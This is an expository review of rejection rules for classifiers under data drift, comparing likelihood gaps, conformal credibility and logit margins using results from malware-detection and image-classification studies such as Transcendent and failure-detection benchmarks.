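How well a rejection rule catches errors depends on how the data have changed. Barbero, Pendlebury and colleagues (2020), in *Transcending TRANSCEND*, list the usual kinds of change. In covariate shift, some inputs become more or less common, as when a car is driven on wet roads more often. In label shift, only the balance of the classes changes, so class-conditional calibration keeps its guarantee within each class. In concept drift, the correct label for the same input changes, as with the worn brakes.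 Their example of concept drift is a new family of malware (malicious software) whose measured features are indistinguishable from those of harmless apps. No rule based only on those features can catch this malware, whether the rule uses the likelihood gap or conformal p-values.

### Low credibility as an alarm

A conformal method can still help to detect drift, without new labels, when its guarantee no longer holds. Credibility is the highest p-value of any possible label, so it is at least as high as the p-value of the true label. Without drift, at most 5 per cent of inputs should have a credibility of 0.05 or less, on average over calibration sets. If 150 of the last 1,000 inputs have a credibility that low, the data have almost certainly changed.

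Barbero and colleagues treat low credibility as a high probability that an input has drifted, but credibility is a p-value and doesn't measure that probability. Even without drift, some inputs get low credibility, and the chance that a low-credibility input has drifted also depends on how common drifted inputs are.

The likelihood gap can provide much the same alarm. A user can find the gap that 5 per cent of calibration examples fall below, then check whether more than 5 per cent of new inputs fall below it. With two classes and the usual pooled score, both alarms respond when drift moves inputs towards the boundary, but not when it moves them away. Malware that imitates harmless apps well, for example, can get a large gap and high credibility.

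### Transcend and Transcendent

The best-known evidence that credibility works better under drift comes from malware detection, where attackers keep changing their programs to evade it. *Transcend* (Jordaney, Sharad and colleagues, 2017) proposed a conformal method to warn that a classifier is becoming outdated before its accuracy drops sharply, and applied it to Android and Windows malware. The method accepts a prediction only if the p-value of the predicted class, called "credibility" in this work, reaches a cut-off for that class. This p-value is normally also the highest of any class.

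Barbero and colleagues found two problems with the original. It retrained the classifier once for every training example, which they estimate would take 1.9 years of processor time on their own data. The Android test also imitated drift by joining two separate collections of apps, which differed far more than apps from successive years do, and this made the drifted apps easier to spot.

Their successor, Transcendent, calibrates with less computation and uses a more realistic test. It draws on 232,848 benign and 26,387 malicious Android apps from 2014 to 2018. It trains and calibrates a classifier called Drebin on the 2014 apps, then tests it on each of the next 48 months without retraining. Drebin is a linear support vector machine, which places a flat boundary between benign and malicious apps based on features such as the permissions an app requests. The nonconformity score is the negative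 of an app's distance from the boundary, so credibility is the share of calibration apps in the predicted class that lie no further from the boundary than the new app.

The researchers calibrated in three ways. The single split is ordinary split conformal calibration. The ten-fold version holds out each tenth of the training data in turn, pools the resulting scores, and uses them with one classifier trained on all the training data. The voting version keeps all ten classifiers, each with its own calibration set, and accepts a prediction if most of them would accept it.

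To set the cut-offs, they tried up to 100,000 random pairs, one value for each class. They chose the pair with the highest F1 on accepted calibration apps, among those that rejected less than 15 per cent. F1 is a common measure of detection:

F1 = 2 × detected malware / (2 × detected malware + false alarms + missed malware)

F1 is 1 for perfect detection and 0 if the classifier detects nothing. The researchers summarized the 48 months with the area under time, which is the area under a line joining the monthly F1 values, scaled so that a constant F1 of 1 gives an area of 1. It is close to a plain average of the monthly values.

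| Area under time of F1 | Ten-fold | Single split | Voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| All apps, credibility runs | 0.480 | 0.440 | 0.483 |
| All apps, probability runs | 0.456 | 0.405 | 0.455 |
| Accepted apps, credibility | 0.829 | 0.762 | 0.950 |
| Accepted apps, output probability | 0.531 | 0.388 | 0.532 |
| Rejected apps, credibility | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.064 |
| Rejected apps, output probability | 0.410 | 0.426 | 0.410 |

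By this measure, credibility does far better than the probability rule, which barely improved on no rejection and made results slightly worse with the single split. Adding cut-offs on confidence raised the single split's result for accepted apps from 0.762 to 0.887 and hardly changed the other two.

The cut-offs rejected about 26 apps a day on average, above the 15 per cent limit of about 20, and the number rose each year. In another run, the researchers minimized rejections while requiring an F1 of at least 0.8 on the calibration data. The rejection rate then stayed below 10 per cent, but F1 on the accepted apps fell over time. A user who tunes on old data can choose whether drift mainly affects the rejection rate or F1, but can't keep both steady.

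### What an F1 of zero means

F1 doesn't count benign apps that the classifier labels correctly, so the zeros in the table mean only that the rejected apps included no correctly detected malware. They don't support Barbero and colleagues' interpretation that the classifier would have misclassified every rejected app. At 26 a day, the rule rejected about 38,600 apps over the 48 months, which is more than all the malware in the dataset. At least 12,000 of them were therefore benign, and F1 doesn't measure how many of those the classifier labeled correctly.

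The most likely way to get exactly zero in all 48 months is to reject only apps that the classifier calls benign, because such a rule can never reject a correct detection. It also does very well on F1, as a made-up example shows. Suppose a classifier checks 1,000 apps, 100 of them malicious. It detects 40, misses 60 and raises 20 false alarms. One rule rejects 150 "benign" answers, and another rejects 120 "benign" answers and 30 "malware" answers.

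| | Rejects only "benign" answers | Rejects both kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Missed malware rejected | 50 of 60 | 42 of 60 |
| False alarms rejected | 0 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| Correct detections rejected | 0 of 40 | 20 of 40 |
| Errors rejected in total | 50 of 80 | 52 of 80 |
| F1 of accepted apps | 0.73 | 0.59 |
| F1 of rejected apps | 0 | 0.43 |

Both rules reject 150 apps. The rule that rejects both "benign" and "malicious" answers catches slightly more errors but scores much lower on both F1 measures, a pattern that resembles the Transcendent results. If missed malware is the main danger, the rule that rejects only "benign" answers is better here, because it catches 50 missed malicious apps instead of 42. But that advantage comes from rejecting only "benign" answers, which a user could also do with a probability or a likelihood gap.

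Tuning for F1 pushes the cut-offs towards such a rule. Rejecting a correct "benign" answer does not lower F1, so the search can use its whole rejection allowance on "benign" answers.

A smaller experiment in the same paper suggests that this can go badly wrong. It compared random search with exhaustive search, training on one month and testing on the other 59. Without rejection, the paper reports 19,486 false negatives and a recall (the share of "positive" apps that the classifier identifies) of 0.92. The dataset has only 26,387 malicious apps, so these figures are possible only if benign apps count as positive. The 19,486 false negatives are then benign apps that the classifier called malware, and the 3,529 listed false positives are malware that it missed.

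| | False alarms accepted | Missed malware accepted | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rejection | 19,486 | 3,529 | 0.95 |
| Exhaustive search | 0 | 2,187 | 0.99 |
| Random search | 0 | 3,259 | 0.99 |

With benign apps as the positive class, F1 ignores correctly detected malware, so rejecting "malware" answers can't lower it. Both searches removed every false alarm, but so would rejecting every "malware" answer. Random search rejected only 270 of the 3,529 malicious apps that the classifier missed, about 8 per cent. Barbero and colleagues see no significant difference between the two searches, although one accepts over 1,000 more of these missed apps than the other.

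### Why did credibility win?

Credibility should not have ranked the apps any better than a probability based on the same distance. In the single-split version, it never falls as an app's distance from the boundary grows. The usual way to get probabilities from a support vector machine is to fit an S-shaped curve to that distance, which also preserves the order. Among apps with the same predicted class, both scores therefore put the most doubtful first in the same order, apart from ties. For any pair of credibility cut-offs, one for each class, there is a pair of probability cut-offs that rejects the same apps. (This need not hold for the voting version, where ten different classifiers take part.)

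The researchers don't explain in the paper's main text how they obtained the probabilities or whether they used a separate cut-off for each class. A single cut-off could account for much of the result. Only about a tenth of the apps are malicious, so "malware" answers may well be less certain than "benign" ones, and a single cut-off would then reject many correct detections. Rejected apps in the probability runs had an F1 of over 0.4, so those runs rejected some correct detections.

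The probability runs also had a slightly lower F1 before rejection, by 0.024 to 0.035, although they used the same training and calibration data. The predicted labels must have changed, possibly because the fitted curve crossed 50 per cent away from the original boundary and some apps changed class. This F1 difference is much smaller than the gap of 0.3 to 0.4 between the results for accepted apps.

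The clearest evidence comes from a test on Windows programs. Barbero and colleagues used 47,888 benign and 69,202 malicious files from 2017, and boosted decision trees, which combine many small trees. The nonconformity score was the classifier's output probability, with its sign set by the predicted class. Credibility therefore added no information about a file, and within each predicted class it again ranked files in the same order as the probability, so any advantage could only come from the cut-offs. They report that credibility did better, and that the probability rule rejected many correct predictions.

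They also tested a conformal rejecter that Linusson's group published in 2018. The rejecter used a random forest of 100 trees and the margin between the two class likelihoods, and rejected 15 per cent of each month's apps. Over 24 months, its F1 was about the same on accepted apps, rejected apps and all apps, so it failed to separate correct predictions from wrong ones. With two classes and a pooled calibration set, a margin score puts inputs in the same order as the likelihood gap, so this is also a poor result for the gap.

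Barbero and colleagues attribute the failure to the loss of exchangeability. But Transcendent uses the same kind of p-values on the same drifting apps, so the loss affects it too. The remaining differences are the classifier, the comparison with one class at a time, and cut-offs tuned on labelled data for the same measure used to compare the methods. On a collection of PDF files with little drift, the margin-based rejecter was much more effective than on the apps, but it still did worse than credibility and even plain probabilities.

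### Later tests on the same apps

The Transcendent apps are now commonly used for testing. *DRMD* (2025) presents a malware detector for drifting data and tests it on these apps and Hypercube, a newer collection. Herzog, Eusebi and Cavallaro (2025), in *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks*, compared credibility with simpler scores on both collections and two others. The test isn't independent, because Cavallaro also co-wrote Transcend and Transcendent, but it is a much better comparison of the scores.

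The setup differs from the earlier one. Each month, the classifier labels the new apps and is then updated with the true labels of its least certain predictions, a fixed number from 50 to 400. Herzog and colleagues also set the cut-offs without labels, choosing the value that would have rejected the intended number of apps per month over the previous six months. The conformal and plain versions received true labels for different apps, so their classifiers are similar but not identical.

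The table gives results for 200 apps a month. The plain score is the distance from the boundary for the linear classifier and the top likelihood for a small neural network. Credibility comes from a voting version with five classifiers. "Excess error" is the accepted error rate averaged over all rejection rates, minus what a perfect ranking of the same predictions would achieve, so lower is better. "Errors caught" is the share of a month's errors that are among the 200 most doubtful apps.

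| Apps, classifier and score | Excess error (percentage points) | Errors caught | Change in F1 from rejecting (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcendent, linear, distance | 1.14 | 34.7% | +2.0 |
| Transcendent, linear, credibility | 1.37 | 30.2% | +4.2 |
| Transcendent, network, top likelihood | 0.91 | 41.8% | +3.7 |
| Transcendent, network, credibility | 1.02 | 28.0% | +2.5 |
| Hypercube, linear, distance | 5.43 | 18.1% | −5.8 |
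| Hypercube, linear, credibility | 5.33 | 17.1% | +3.3 |
| Hypercube, network, top likelihood | 4.69 | 19.0% | −4.4 |
| Hypercube, network, credibility | 4.77 | 16.1% | +3.7 |

Credibility's large lead has disappeared. On the Transcendent apps, the plain scores caught a larger share of errors for both classifiers at all four monthly label counts. Neither method had consistently lower excess error. Across the four label counts, credibility from the voting version had lower excess error in all eight comparisons on the AndroZoo collection, the plain scores had lower excess error in seven of eight on APIGraph, and the results on the Transcendent apps were split.

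On Hypercube, credibility still has a far better F1 even though it catches fewer errors. Herzog and colleagues explain that F1 depends heavily on which class's predictions are rejected, because rejecting a correct detection lowers it and rejecting a correct "benign" answer doesn't. Credibility compares each app with its own predicted class. If "malware" answers tend to lie close to the boundary, a single cut-off on the raw distance will reject them most often, while a single cut-off on credibility will spread the rejections more evenly between the classes. Separate gap cut-offs for each class would have a similar effect.

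A test of two scores on the same predictions confirms that F1 can mislead. Chen, Ding and Wagner published a network in 2023 that measures the uncertainty of its predictions by comparing each app with similar training apps. Herzog and colleagues ran an adapted version on Hypercube, with 400 labels a month. When they replaced the network's top likelihood with this comparison score, the share of errors caught fell from 27.4 to 17.2 per cent, but F1 on the accepted apps rose from 25.8 to 43.2 per cent. Part of the rise may come from more rejections, since the comparison score rejected 16.2 per cent of apps and the top likelihood rejected 10.2 per cent.

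Measuring strangeness directly does not guarantee better results under drift either. CADE, a 2021 method by Yang and co-authors, scores an app by how unusual its distance is from the centre of the nearest known group. On Hypercube, the new malware mostly looked ordinary, and 16.8 per cent of predictions were wrong among the 1 per cent of apps rated least strange, about twice the typical error rate of 8.1 per cent. On the Transcendent apps, the distance score ranked errors better than the same network's top likelihood, though both did badly.

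Credibility did have an advantage when cut-offs were left unchanged. Herzog and colleagues also tried keeping each cut-off where it stood in June 2022, when it would have rejected 400 apps a month. Fewer apps arrived later, so a rule that kept rejecting the same share would have averaged about 295 a month. The cut-off on the neural network's credibility averaged 288, and the one on its top likelihood averaged 104. One likely reason is that retraining changes the typical size of the network's likelihoods, whereas p-values are calculated by comparing each app with the current calibration set. A gap cut-off needs resetting after each retraining, while a credibility cut-off seems to keep its rejection rate steadier.

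But it became worse at finding errors. With 400 labels a month on Hypercube, the probability that an error looked more doubtful than a correct prediction fell between the first and last six months, from 0.71 to 0.61 using the network's credibility and from 0.72 to 0.65 using its top likelihood. Guessing would give 0.50.

### Weighting the calibration examples

Some conformal methods try to restore the guarantee under drift. Weighted conformal prediction is for covariate shift, where the mix of inputs changes but each input keeps the same chance of each label. It gives every calibration example a weight, equal to how common such inputs are now divided by how common they were at calibration. The p-value is then a share of the total weight instead of a share of the examples:

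p-value = (weight of calibration examples scoring at least as high + weight of the new input) / (weight of all calibration examples + weight of the new input)

Suppose half of the car's 1,000 calibration states came from wet roads, and the car now spends 90 per cent of its time on them. Each wet state gets a weight of 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 and each dry state 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. The weights still add up to 1,000, but the p-values become less precise. The calibration set is now equivalent to about 610 equally weighted examples, by the usual formula of the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of their squares.

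The guarantee holds exactly only if the weights are right. In practice the user has to estimate them, often by training a second classifier to tell old inputs from new ones and using the ratio of its two likelihoods. This requires those likelihoods to be accurate probabilities, an assumption that conformal prediction lets the user avoid making about the first classifier. Weighting also can't make up for conditions missing from the calibration set, such as icy roads. And it doesn't correct for worn brakes or newly disguised malware, where the correct labels for the same inputs have changed.

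With two classes, weighting mostly moves the rejection cut-off. Two inputs with the same gap can now get different decisions, but only because the formula includes the new input's own weight, and that effect is usually tiny when the calibration set is large. A user of the likelihood gap can apply the same weights when estimating the error rate among accepted inputs at each cut-off.

### Adjusting the level as labels arrive

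Adaptive conformal inference, which Gibbs and Candès published in 2021, makes no assumption about how the data change. Instead, it changes the significance level after each input:

new level = old level + γ × (target − miss)

Here "miss" is 1 if the last prediction set left out the true label and 0 otherwise, and γ is a small step size. The level falls sharply after a miss and rises slightly after each success. If the level reaches zero or less, the set contains every label, so there can be no miss and the level must rise. If it reaches one or more, the set is empty, so there must be a miss and the level must fall. The level therefore stays between −γ and 1 + γ.

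Adding up the steps gives the guarantee. After T inputs, the level has moved by γ × (T × target − number of misses). Since it can't have moved by more than 1 + γ, the number of misses can't differ from T × target by more than (1 + γ)/γ. With γ = 0.01, the difference is at most 101 misses, however the data drift. Over 100,000 inputs with a target of 1 per cent, there would be between 899 and 1,101 misses.

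This guarantee applies over the long run, and the method can meet it crudely. With a level of 1 per cent and γ = 0.01, one miss lowers the level to 0.01 per cent. If there are 1,000 calibration examples, no p-value can be that low, so the rule rejects the next nine inputs whatever they are. It then gradually loosens until the next miss. Like the ordinary guarantee, this one covers prediction sets, not accepted predictions.

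The adjustment can even make a rejection rule accept more inputs after a miss, when it should accept fewer. Every miss lowers the level, even if the set was empty and the rule rejected the input, and lowering the level makes the rule accept more inputs whenever the level is above the network's own error rate. A user who wants to control accepted errors could apply the same kind of adjustment to a gap cut-off instead, raising it after each accepted error and lowering it slightly after each correct acceptance.

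Either version needs the true label of every input soon after the prediction. For the car, a model checker could supply the labels, and it took about a second per state in the cruise-control experiments. It would need up-to-date equations, or it would repeat the network's mistake about the worn brakes. For malware, labelling every app isn't feasible. Barbero and colleagues cite an estimate that an average company can label 80 apps a day, and their test data arrived at well over 100 a day. Labelling only the rejected apps wouldn't be enough, because the errors that matter most are among the accepted ones.

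## How well does the likelihood gap find errors in image and text classifiers?

Most tests on images and text use the top likelihood, so their results apply only partly to the gap. In a large 2022 benchmark, no newer score consistently beat the top likelihood. With two classes, the same is true of the gap, because the gap and the top likelihood rank inputs in the same order. With many classes, it is only roughly true, and a margin computed before softmax can do much better than the top likelihood.

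Critics usually say that likelihoods are overconfident and sensitive to the scale of the network's raw scores. The sensitivity to scale matters more for rejection because it can change how the inputs are ranked.

### Overconfidence

A network is overconfident if its likelihoods are higher than its accuracy, for example if it is right only 80 per cent of the time when its top likelihood is 0.95. If inputs with smaller gaps are still more likely to be misclassified, a higher cut-off corrects for this.

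In *Improvement of Rejection for AI Safety through Loss-Based Monitoring*, Scholz, Hauer and colleagues use "overconfident" more broadly, for any wrong prediction with a high likelihood, even if such errors are no more common than the likelihoods imply. If a network's likelihoods are perfectly accurate, about 100 of every 10,000 predictions with a likelihood of 0.99 will still be wrong. With two classes, neither the gap nor conformal p-values based on it can separate these errors from the 9,900 correct predictions.

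Inputs unlike the training data are a worse problem. *Fail-Controlled Classifiers*, by Khokhar, Zoppi and colleagues, cites a finding that piecewise linear networks, a common type, almost always give high likelihoods far from their training data. Along a straight line leading away from the data, the network's raw scores eventually change at constant rates, so the highest score's lead over the others usually keeps growing. The top likelihood and the gap then both approach 1.

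### The scale of the logits

Most papers call the raw scores before softmax "logits". Temperature scaling, a common remedy for overconfidence, divides all the logits by one positive number T, the temperature. A temperature above 1 brings the likelihoods closer together, and one below 1 spreads them further apart. The highest logit stays the highest, so the predicted class doesn't change.

With two classes, the order of the gaps doesn't change either. If the two logits differ by d, the gap is

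gap = (1 − e^(−d/T)) / (1 + e^(−d/T))

This rises with d at every temperature. Temperature scaling therefore only moves the cut-off and can't change how well a gap rule ranks "safe" and "unsafe" states.

With three classes, temperature scaling can reverse the order of two inputs. Suppose input A has logits of 2, 0 and −10, and input B has logits of 2.4, 0 and 0.

| Temperature | Top likelihood of A | Top likelihood of B | Gap of A | Gap of B |
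|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.982 | 0.984 | 0.964 | 0.976 |
| 1 | 0.881 | 0.846 | 0.762 | 0.770 |
| 2 | 0.730 | 0.624 | 0.461 | 0.436 |

At a temperature of 0.5, A is the more doubtful input by both measures, and at 2, B is. At 1, the two measures rank them differently. B's top class has a larger lead than A's, but it has two rivals and A's has only one. The number of rivals matters more at a high temperature, since at a low one almost only the strongest rival counts.

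Liang, Peng and Sun (2024) prove the general version for the top likelihood in *Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts*. As the logits grow, the ranking of inputs by top likelihood approaches their ranking by logit margin, which is the highest logit minus the second highest. The same is true of the ranking by likelihood gap. Dividing every logit by the same temperature never changes the ranking by logit margin. In the example, the margins are 2 for A and 2.4 for B, so A's margin is smaller at every temperature.

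Liang and colleagues illustrate the problem with four overlapping clouds of points and the best possible linear classifier. Multiplying its logits by 0.1, 1, 2 or 4 changed the error rates among the accepted points but not the predictions. This example has a natural scale. Each cloud has a variance of 0.15, so multiplying the logits by 1/0.15, or about 6.7, gives the true class probabilities, and by Chow's argument the top likelihood is then the best possible measure. Liang and colleagues tried only smaller multipliers, and they wrongly conclude that no scale is the natural one and that comparisons between likelihood-based scores are therefore unreliable.

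Nobody knows the right scale, but a user can estimate a temperature from labelled examples. Dadalto, Romanelli and colleagues (2023) tested whether this helps in *A Data-Driven Measure of Relative Uncertainty for Misclassification Detection*. They used a score called Doctor, which is one minus the sum of the squared likelihoods, and set the cut-off so that the rule accepted 95 per cent of the correct predictions. With a ResNet-50 network on ImageNet, the fitted temperature cut the share of errors that the rule accepted from 76.0 to 55.4 per cent. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, where the likelihoods were already fairly accurate, it changed the share by less than three percentage points and raised it in one of the four cases.

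The ImageNet network's likelihoods differed from its accuracy by 41 percentage points on average, and many of them must have been too low. ResNet-50 usually labels at least three quarters of ImageNet correctly, so overconfidence can account for at most 25 of those points.

Large logits also cause the rounding that makes very confident predictions impossible to rank. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, measured how often the computer rounded the top likelihood to exactly 1. For a vision transformer, a large image network, this happened with 82 per cent of CIFAR-10 images at the usual 32-bit precision. The probability that an error looked more doubtful than a correct prediction was 0.86 at 32-bit precision and 0.95 at 64-bit. Researchers who ignore this rounding may be comparing their new method with a needlessly weak version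 of the old one.

### The top likelihood against newer scores

Jaeger and colleagues wanted to compare scores that separate research communities had tested in different ways. They trained classifiers on six image collections: animals photographed by automatic cameras, tissue samples, house numbers, ImageNet objects, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They then tested the classifiers on new images from the same source and on several kinds of changed data. Some of the changed images came from new places or showed new varieties of a known class. Others had one of 15 kinds of damage, such as noise or blur, at one of five strengths. A third group showed objects from classes absent from the training data.

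The benchmark includes the top likelihood, the highest logit and several scores that need extra training. ConfidNet trains an additional network to estimate the likelihood of the true class. DeepGamblers trains the classifier with an option to abstain, and a method by DeVries and Taylor trains it to give a confidence value with its answer. The researchers also averaged the likelihoods over 50 passes through the network, each with a random part switched off. They did not test the gap or a conformal rule.

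The table gives some of the results for small convolutional networks. The figures are accepted error rates averaged over all rejection rates, so lower is better.

| Score | Animals, same places | Animals, new places | Tissue, same hospitals | Tissue, new hospital | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10, damaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top likelihood | 6.2% | 7.0% | 1.0% | 14.3% | 0.56% | 9.3% |
| Top likelihood, 50 passes | 5.3% | 6.6% | 0.69% | 15.1% | 0.52% | 8.1% |
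| ConfidNet | 14.3% | 14.4% | 0.50% | 13.2% | 0.53% | 8.9% |
| DeepGamblers | 10.1% | 8.9% | 0.41% | 21.8% | 0.54% | 8.9% |
| DeVries and Taylor | 9.6% | 10.0% | 3.4% | 28.2% | 0.52% | 9.8% |

Jaeger and colleagues correctly conclude that none of the newer methods beats the top likelihood across a realistic range of failures, but a newer method can still beat it on particular datasets. ConfidNet did better than the plain version in both tests on tissue and both on CIFAR-10, but had more than twice the plain version's error rate on the animals. Without testing a newer score on a new problem, a user has no good reason to expect it to help. The version with 50 passes is a strong choice, though some of its advantage comes from more accurate predictions rather than better rejection.

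The tissue task has only two classes, tumour and no tumour, so the top likelihood, the gap, a pooled conformal rule and entropy, which measures how evenly the likelihoods are spread, all rank inputs in the same order. The results for the top likelihood on this task therefore also apply to the gap and to the pooled rule's ranking, and entropy had exactly the same results.

They also show that a good ranking helps little when the data change. At the new hospital, the average accepted error rate rose from 1.0 to 14.3 per cent for the small network and from about 0.01 to 6.3 per cent for the vision transformer.

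Scores designed to detect novelty did better only on novel classes. For a transformer trained on CIFAR-10, a score based on distance from the training classes had an average accepted error rate of 18.5 per cent when the test included unrelated photographs, against 20.8 per cent for the top likelihood. On damaged CIFAR-10 images, the distance score was clearly worse, at 1.6 per cent against 1.0 per cent.

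### The logit margin

Liang and colleagues found the logit margin in a 1989 handwriting recognizer by Yann LeCun and co-workers, but in almost no later work. They tested it on four accurate ImageNet classifiers, using the original ImageNet test images and several kinds of changed data. The table gives average accepted error rates on the original images. Its first two columns of results cover only the strictest rules, which accept at most a tenth of the images.

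| Classifier | Top likelihood, up to 10% accepted | Logit margin, up to 10% accepted | Top likelihood, all rules | Logit margin, all rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EVA | 3.20% | 0.16% | 3.38% | 2.39% |
| ConvNeXt | 2.26% | 0.10% | 3.66% | 3.02% |
| ResNeXt | 2.28% | 0.12% | 4.11% | 3.17% |
| VOLO | 1.31% | 0.31% | 3.72% | 3.44% |

Among the strictest rules, those using the logit margin accepted between a quarter and a twentieth as many errors as those using the top likelihood. With EVA, making the top-likelihood rule stricter even raised its error rate. The average was 2.36 per cent for rules that accepted up to half of the images, but 3.20 per cent for rules that accepted up to a tenth. This is probably because the top likelihood depends on the total for all 999 other classes, including hundreds that are not plausible alternatives.

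These results for the logit margin do not apply to the likelihood gap, although both measures are called "margin". If the runner-up has a likelihood of 0.01, the gap is only 0.01 below the top likelihood, so the gap probably ranks the most confident images almost as badly as the top likelihood does. Liang and colleagues did not test the gap. Switching from the gap to the logit margin only avoids rounding errors when there are two classes, but the logit margin is the better choice when there are 1,000.

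The logit margin mostly kept its advantage when the researchers mixed in damaged images and photographs of unknown objects. EVA's error rate at the strict end was then 0.34 per cent with the logit margin and 5.21 per cent with the top likelihood. VOLO was a partial exception, since on a mixture of ordinary and damaged images the logit margin did slightly worse across all rules, at 9.72 per cent against 9.59 per cent for the top likelihood.

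The logit margin brought no clear gain on two other tasks. For a classifier that sorts wild animals into 178 classes, the averages over all rules were 10.2 per cent for the logit margin and 10.0 per cent for the top likelihood. For a text classifier that sorts Amazon reviews into five classes, the averages were 12.5 and 12.3 per cent, and the figures at the strict end were 1.11 and 1.14 per cent. The large improvement may therefore depend on how a network was trained or on its number of classes, so a user should check for it on labelled examples.

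Liang and colleagues measured only how well each score ranks the inputs. They left the choice of a cut-off to later work, but a user can apply the binomial bound directly to the logit margin to choose one.

### A direct comparison with a conformal rule

Dadalto and colleagues compared the top likelihood with a rule built on conformal prediction sets. They tested DenseNet-121 and ResNet-34 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with three training methods for each. They used part of the test images for calibration and tuning and the rest for evaluation, and repeated the split ten times.

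The conformal rule rejects an image if the second-highest likelihood in its prediction set exceeds a threshold. As in the researchers' temperature test, the results are reported at the threshold where each rule accepts 95 per cent of the correct predictions. The table shows the share of errors that each rule accepted, averaged over the three training methods. ODIN uses the top likelihood, with a tuned temperature and a small, calculated change to each image before classification. Rel-U is the researchers' own score.

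| Network and images | Top likelihood | Conformal rule | ODIN | Rel-U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121, CIFAR-10 | 42.7% | 39.8% | 31.2% | 26.0% |
| DenseNet-121, CIFAR-100 | 47.8% | 46.5% | 42.9% | 39.7% |
| ResNet-34, CIFAR-10 | 40.0% | 42.3% | 28.1% | 17.1% |
| ResNet-34, CIFAR-100 | 49.0% | 43.2% | 42.5% | 36.0% |

The conformal rule accepted fewer errors than the top likelihood in eight of the twelve cases and more in four. The average difference was only about two percentage points, while results for the same case often varied by several points from split to split. A DenseNet with ordinary training would misclassify about 600 of 10,000 CIFAR-10 images. The top likelihood would accept about 196 of those errors and the conformal rule about 190.

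The comparison is weaker evidence about conformal rejection than it seems, because the rule it uses is neither the usual conformal rule nor a cut-off on the likelihood gap. The method adds labels to a set in order of likelihood, so in any set with several labels, the second-highest likelihood belongs to the runner-up. The rule therefore ranks images by the runner-up's likelihood, and the conformal step only exempts images with one-label sets from rejection.

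Tuning made a bigger difference than the conformal step. Dadalto and colleagues tuned ODIN, Doctor and Rel-U but not the plain top likelihood. ODIN accepted fewer errors than the conformal rule in ten of the twelve cases and almost the same number in the other two.

Rel-U learns the pattern of a network's mistakes from labelled examples. It gives each pair of classes a weight, which is high for pairs that split the likelihood when the network is wrong, such as cats and dogs. To compute the score, it multiplies the two likelihoods in each pair by each other and by the pair's weight, then adds up the results. An image with likelihoods of 0.6 for "cat" and 0.4 for "dog" therefore gets a more doubtful score than one with 0.6 for "cat" and 0.4 for "truck". A rule based on the gap alone cannot distinguish the two images, because the gap is 0.2 in both.

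With two classes there is only one pair, so the score is a constant times 1 − g², where g is the gap, and it ranks inputs exactly as the gap does. Even with more classes, the learned weights did not help by themselves. Without a tuned temperature or changes to the images, Rel-U accepted 32.7 per cent of the ordinarily trained DenseNet's errors on CIFAR-10, the same share as the plain top likelihood. With tuning, Rel-U accepted 18.3 per cent and ODIN 24.5 per cent.

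### Catching errors with a high likelihood

Scholz and colleagues tried to catch the errors that a cut-off on the likelihood must miss. They trained a second network to recognize images on which the first one does badly:

1. Run the first network on labelled images that it has not trained on.
2. Compute its loss on each image, which is minus the logarithm of the likelihood it gave the true class.
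3. Mark the images whose loss is above a chosen threshold.
4. Train the second network to recognize the marked images, and reject any new image that it flags.

The likelihood gap was tested on images of 43 kinds of German traffic sign and on small pictures of clothing, and compared with a cut-off on the top likelihood. The error rates among accepted predictions were calculated from the published counts.

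| Images and rule | Rejection rate | Errors caught | Accepted error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs, second network | 44.7% | 77.9% | 3.8% |
| Traffic signs, top likelihood of 0.8 | 14.8% | 76.0% | 2.7% |
| Clothing, second network | 37.1% | 82.6% | 3.3% |
| Clothing, top likelihood of 0.9 | 29.0% | 83.8% | 2.7% |

The second network caught some errors with high likelihoods. But on the traffic signs, it rejected three times as many images as the likelihood cut-off to catch about the same share of errors. On the clothing data, it also missed some errors that the cut-off caught.

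Scholz and colleagues argue that high-likelihood errors are the worst kind because a system will rely on them. This is true of a system that takes more risk when the likelihood is high. If a controller acts on every accepted prediction in the same way, an error at 0.85 is as dangerous as one at 0.99. The likelihood cut-off was the better rule for such a controller in both tests.

The second network also rejected every example of three rare kinds of traffic sign. A car with this monitor would never act on those signs, and you couldn't tell this from the overall rejection rate.

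A monitor can also combine likelihoods with other evidence. *Design, framework and benchmark of safety monitors for black-box classifiers* (Khokhar, Zoppi and colleagues, 2026) presents SPROUT, which uses nine measures of uncertainty together to decide whether to reject. Two are simple functions of the likelihoods: one minus the top likelihood, and entropy. Others check whether different classifiers agree, whether the classifier gives similar training examples the same label, and how well a network trained to compress and rebuild inputs can rebuild the new one. The nine include neither the gap nor a conformal p-value. With two classes, the gap would add nothing to the two likelihood measures, but the other checks could expose an error even when the gap is large.

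Khokhar and colleagues tested SPROUT on 35 datasets of tables and images with more than 20 classifiers. They report that it consistently rejected a significant share of the errors, and in some cases all of them. Catching every error is impressive only if the rejection rate is low, so they also measured what share of the rejected predictions were wrong. SPROUT needs only the classifier's inputs and outputs, so it can be used with a classifier whose inner workings are secret. It requires extra computation for every input, including searches through the training data and runs of other models.

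## What test data can show a difference in safety?

A rejection rule's catch rate is the share of the classifier's errors that it rejects, so the sample size for measuring this rate is the number of errors the classifier makes. In the 2019 experiment by Bortolussi and colleagues, the cruise-control network got 6 of 10,000 test states wrong, and the conformal rule caught 5 of them.

The exact 95 per cent interval, also called the Clopper–Pearson interval, is the range of true catch rates that fit the number of errors caught in a test reasonably well. If the true rate were at the lower end, a count as high as the observed one or higher would occur only 2.5 per cent of the time, and the same holds at the upper end for a count as low or lower. *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis* (2026) gives a beta-distribution formula for both ends. If a method catches 5 of 6 errors, the interval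 runs from 36 to 99.6 per cent.

Across all three systems in that experiment, the conformal rules caught 43 of 44 errors. The interval for that rate is 88.0 to 99.9 per cent, so the rules might miss about one error in eight, or fewer than one in a thousand. A rival method that caught 40 of 44 would have an interval from 78 to 97 per cent, so even three extra misses would be weak evidence of a real difference. The combined figure also mostly describes the nerve-cell network, which made 31 of the 44 errors.

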